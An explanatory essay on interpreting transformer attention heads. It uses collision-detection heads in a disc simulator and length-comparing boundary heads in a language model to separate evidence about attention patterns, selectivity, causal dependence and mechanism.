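Induction heads are known for copying, but three of the five most important heads in the copying task were in the first layer, where induction heads can't form. Ranking heads by their induction pattern would have given a different list. Induction heads may still contribute to the task, because many later heads depend on the first layer and several induction heads may compensate when only one is missing. The result also doesn't show that the five heads specialise in copying, since in a larger rerun the gap between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was no bigger than chance could explain.

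A null result can have explanations other than redundancy. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. It ranks the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matches known regulatory links between genes. Removing the top-ranked heads didn't noticeably harm the model's predictions about genetic perturbations. The paper describes this as distributed redundancy, meaning that other heads replace the missing ones, but also suggests that the useful computation happens in the value vectors and the layers that process each position separately. In that case, the model may never have needed those attention patterns for this task.

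Anyone who defends a head's label by citing redundancy should therefore say which heads are redundant and remove them together. This would take little compute in the disc simulator, where an average training run has ten collision detection heads. Those heads form 1,024 subsets, and testing each subset on a few hundred states requires no further training.

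## From detecting an event to implementing an algorithm

Suppose someone ran all 1,024 of those ablations and found that the simulator can't handle collisions without its collision detection heads. We would know that the heads matter, but not what they compute. "This head detects collisions" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Attention: the head gives large weights to touching discs. Plots of its attention pattern are enough to show this.
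2. Selectivity: the head gives touching discs much more weight than similar discs that don't touch. This takes a comparison over many states, with near misses in the baseline.
3. Dependence: the network's predictions for colliding discs rely on the head's output. This takes an intervention with matched controls.
4. Mechanism: the head's query and key matrices produce a large dot product when two discs overlap, and its value and output matrices write what the next step of the calculation needs. This takes an analysis of the weights and a measurement of what the output contains. It also takes an intervention that changes this content and shifts the prediction by the amount the algorithm implies.

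Only evidence for mechanism justifies saying that a head implements a step of an algorithm. Kadem and Zheng use a weaker standard. They treat attention plots as a source of plausible hypotheses and require causal intervention to establish which components drive a computation. But even a successful ablation doesn't show whether a head detects contact or only nearness.

### The steps of a collision

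Leaving out the walls, the force law gives disc i the acceleration

a_i = Σ_j [1000 (1 − d_ij) + 10 u_ij] n_ij

The sum runs over the discs that overlap disc i. The unit vector n_ij points from j to i, and u_ij is the speed at which the two discs approach each other. To evaluate this formula, the network has to carry out four steps or find a shortcut that gives the same answer.

| Step | Where it could happen | Does the attention pattern show it? |
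|---|---|---|
| Find the overlapping discs | Queries and keys, perhaps with a final check in a feed-forward layer | Partly |
| Obtain their positions and velocities | Values and output matrix | No |
| Compute the spring and damping terms | Feed-forward layers | Only if the weights follow the overlap |
| Add the forces | Across heads and layers | It shows only which discs share a head |

The other disc's position and velocity are four numbers, which fit easily in a head's 16-dimensional value vector. Precision is a bigger problem. With a spring constant of 1000, an error of 0.01 in the other disc's position changes the acceleration by 10. If a probe trained to read that disc's horizontal position from the head's output explained 99% of the variance, its typical error in a box 28 wide would still be about 0.8, which is far too large for computing a force. We should therefore measure the probe's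 error in units of distance, and it should be well below 0.01.

A head generally can't copy the force from disc j, because disc j's value vector is the same whichever disc attends to it, while the force depends on both discs. The natural place to compute the force is a feed-forward layer, which processes each disc's vector separately after attention has brought in information from the others. These layers use the function max(0, z), and in their follow-up paper Hitchcock and colleagues write the overlap of two discs of radius r in the same form, as max(0, 2r − d_ij). A feed-forward layer that had computed the distance could therefore easily test exactly whether two discs are in contact.

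Adding the forces is hard because a head averages the values before any later layer can compute the separate forces. Suppose a disc rests on two others whose centres are 0.7 below its own and 0.7 to either side. Each overlaps it by about 0.01, and together they push it up with a spring force of about 14. If both slide outwards by just over 0.014, they lose contact and the force drops to zero, but their average position stays the same. A head that gave the two discs equal weights, and the same total weight before and after the slide, would write the same position information both times.

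Several heads could solve this problem by each attending to a neighbour in a different direction, for example one to the disc on the lower left and another to the disc on the lower right. That would be one reason for a layer to have several collision detection heads. Plotting each head's attention against the direction of the touching disc would show whether the heads divide the neighbours this way. The collision detection score can't show this because it ignores direction.

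Alternatively, the attention weights could do part of the force calculation. The spring term is also

1000 Σ_j (1/d_ij − 1)(p_i − p_j)

If a head's weight on each touching disc were proportional to 1/d_ij − 1, its output could carry the weighted sum of those discs' positions and the sum of the weights. Together with disc i's own position, these sums determine the spring force for any number of touching discs. Doubling a small overlap would double the weight in such a head, whereas in a head that only selects touching discs, the weight would hardly change once the discs touched.

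Hitchcock and colleagues call the collision detection heads computational structures, which they define as components that perform "an interpretable algorithm or task". Their plots and scores show that the heads attend more to nearby discs than to distant ones, but not that they attend more to touching discs than to near misses. The follow-up study provides evidence that the model depends on all the heads together, but not that it depends on any particular head. There is no published evidence about the mechanism, because neither paper examines what an individual head's weights compute or what its values carry. "Task" is therefore a better description than "algorithm" of what these heads appear to do.

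### How a language model compares two lengths

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives a much fuller account of how heads detect something. It examines how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

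In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

#### Rotating one count onto another

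For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at tokens with that count. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The model represents the line width along a similar curve at newline tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary head" for a head that compares the count i with the width k. Its query, from the current token, depends on i, and its key, from an earlier newline, depends on k. The query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

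A circle shows how this works. Represent the count i by the point (cos θi, sin θi) and the width k by (cos θk, sin θk), where θ is a fixed angle per character. If the head rotates the query by θε and scales the result by s, the dot product is

q · k = s cos(θ(k − i − ε))

(The k on the left is the key.) This is largest when exactly ε characters remain. It depends only on the difference between width and count, so the same head works for any width within the circle's range.

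Suppose a made-up head has θ = 2 degrees, ε = 11 and s = 100, and the rest of the text acts like a single competing token with a dot product of 98. The head then gives the newline a weight of 0.88 when 11 characters remain, 0.45 when 5 or 17 remain, and 0.02 when 21 remain. Unlike the circle, the real curve has ripples that create smaller peaks at the wrong distances, but the softmax largely suppresses these peaks.

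Representing each length by a single number would make the comparison harder. The dot product would be proportional to i × k, which is 2,250 for a count of 45 in a 50-character line and 4,500 for the same count in a 100-character line, even though the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 55. A head could avoid this by using a constant as a second dimension to compute i − k. However, Gurnee and colleagues also point out that 150 counts along a straight line would either need some very long vectors or be too close together to distinguish.

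The evidence for the rotation comes from the head's weights. The researchers trained probes to recognise each count and each width, passed the probe directions through the head's query and key matrices, and compared the results. The directions lined up with a small offset, as the explanation requires. As a control, they ran the same comparison on a random head from the same layer.

#### Why the model needs several boundary heads

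If a boundary head writes the vector a when it attends only to the newline and b when it attends elsewhere, then at an attention weight of w it writes

w a + (1 − w) b

As w changes, this output moves along a straight line. The weight can be the same on both sides of its peak, as it is for 5 and 17 remaining characters in the made-up head, so the output is the same at both distances. Gurnee and colleagues found this ambiguity at the same two distances in a real boundary head. The ambiguity matters for a ten-character word, which fits if 17 characters remain but not if 5 do.

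Other boundary heads in the same layer have different offsets. The ambiguous head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, a second head's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the distances evenly spaced along it. The model has similar sets of about three boundary heads in several layers.

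After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. This correct prediction is better evidence for their explanation than its fit to heads they had already found.

They also found that, late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

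#### What the causal tests changed

Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count by deleting its subspace from the model's vectors in one early layer. This raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension.

In the "aluminum" example, they also changed the count without deleting it. They subtracted the average vector for the original count and added the average for another:

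x_new = x − μ_original + μ_c

Here μ_c is the average vector for a count of c. Making this edit in only six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers, changed whether the model broke the line. They repeated both kinds of test on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining, which the boundary heads help to create. As before, deleting this subspace mainly affected newlines, and replacing its contents changed the prediction of a line break.

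These tests change the information the heads use and write but leave the heads in place. Gurnee and colleagues don't report removing any individual boundary head, so the evidence for how the heads work is stronger than the evidence that the model depends on any particular one. If the explanation is right, removing one head should do the most damage at the distances where its output changes fastest, unless boundary heads in other layers compensate.

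Another experiment tried to disrupt the counting heads, which measure lengths. Some of these heads normally attend from a newline to the previous newline, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, these heads attended to it, and the model became less likely to predict a line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, but those that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the account of counting, though an inserted string can also affect the model in other ways.

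Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might use the longest line or a moving average. They also didn't study how the model handles uncertain counts or documents whose line width changes.

It is less clear whether other models use the same mechanism. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reproduces the newline-prediction tests and position probes in several families of open models, but those results show how the models represent length, not which heads compare lengths. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found them where the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but not where it had to combine information across positions. The rotation also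 varied with architecture, and was much stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models they tested.

#### An equivalent study of collisions

For a collision detection head, the equivalent of the rotation is a dot product that depends on the distance between two discs and rises sharply as they touch. We could place two discs at many positions in the box, pass their vectors through the head's query and key matrices, and plot the dot product. A general collision detector should respond at the same distance everywhere in the box, just as a boundary head works for lines of different widths. In later layers, each disc's vector also contains information about other discs, so we would need to average over many states.

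We could change the position or velocity that the head fetched, which would be equivalent to replacing the character count. Suppose disc j overlaps disc i, and we edit the head's output so that j appears 0.01 closer. If the network uses this position in the spring term, the predicted acceleration of i should rise by about 10. Making j appear to approach 0.5 faster should raise it by about 5 through the damping term. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce increases of both sizes.

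We would first have to find out how the network represents these quantities. Gurnee and colleagues initially made little progress with probes and patching because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. They found the right ones by looking at features that an automatic method had picked out. The simulator might likewise represent something other than position and velocity, such as where a disc will be one step later.

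### When several heads share one function

The boundary heads, like the heads that count characters, are easier to understand as a group than individually. Gurnee and colleagues identified five important counting heads in Claude's first layer, whose combined output explained 93% of the variance in the character count. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rose to 97%.

One of the first-layer heads attends to the previous newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output indicates a short line while it attends to the newline and a longer one afterwards, with a correction for long or short tokens. Other heads switch at different points. The label "distinguishes the first four tokens of a line from later ones" would describe the first head more accurately than "newline head", which its pattern alone might suggest, but it would still leave out the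 head's contribution to the count.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have looked more generally for functions shared between heads. Their 2025 progress report, *Progress on Attention*, describes evidence for "attention superposition", in which a layer spreads its functions over several heads. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

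A replacement model was trained to reproduce what one layer of an 18-layer transformer does. It has 100,000 features, and each moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

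This is moderate evidence that single heads are the wrong unit for many functions, and Jermyn and colleagues interpret it the same way. Restricting each feature to one head can't improve the best possible fit, so only the size of the difference counts as evidence, and part of that difference could arise because the restricted model is harder to train. The comparison measures how compactly features describe a layer, not what happens when someone removes a group of heads.

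Another result suggests that functions may extend across layers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which describe vectors using a small number of features, on the value vectors from two layers. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. But some of this reduction could occur because both layers read similar information, even if their heads don't work together.

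Not every function is spread across heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) divides attention layers into learned units and finds that about 25% of these units are spread across several heads, while single heads mostly implement induction. Whether a head is a good unit of analysis may therefore depend on the function, even within one model.

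Previous-token attention seems to be spread out in at least one model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces. They split the query and key matrices as follows, where h is a head:

W_Q^h = Σ_c u_c^h r_cᵀ  and  W_K^h = Σ_e s_e^h t_eᵀ

Each query piece c reads one direction, r_c, from the current token's vector and writes u_c^h into the query of every head h. Key pieces work the same way. Leaving out the model's encoding of position, the dot product in head h becomes

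q_i · k_j = Σ_c Σ_e (r_c · x_i)(u_c^h · s_e^h)(t_e · x_j)

A single pair of pieces can therefore create similar attention in several heads. In the layer Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. When they removed one query piece, every head in that layer that had attended strongly to recent tokens attended to them much less. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

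This experiment measured attention rather than predictions, so it shows what produces the pattern but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. It also doesn't imply that the heads are redundant. They seem to read from largely separate subspaces, although the evidence is weak. If they do, heads with the same pattern may each move different information from the previous token.

Collision detection heads with identical patterns could divide their work in the same way, and then no single head would provide enough information to compute the force.

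Heads can also have a clear function as a group even if none has one individually. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three "countdown heads" in one layer of a language model that is writing a sentence of a given length. The combined size of their outputs grows steadily as the sentence approaches that length and peaks just before reaching it. The heads are named for this combined output, which no single head's attention pattern would show.

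This means some partial heads in the simulator could be parts of one detector. If one head covers settled discs and another covers falling ones, each looks incomplete alone, but together they detect collisions in both states. To test this, we could try to predict each disc's collision force from its position and velocity plus the output of one head, and then replace that output with the outputs of all the collision detection heads in the layer. If the group predicted the force accurately and no single head did, the group would be the better unit to label. We would then need to remove the whole group, and edit what it writes, to find out whether the network uses it that way.
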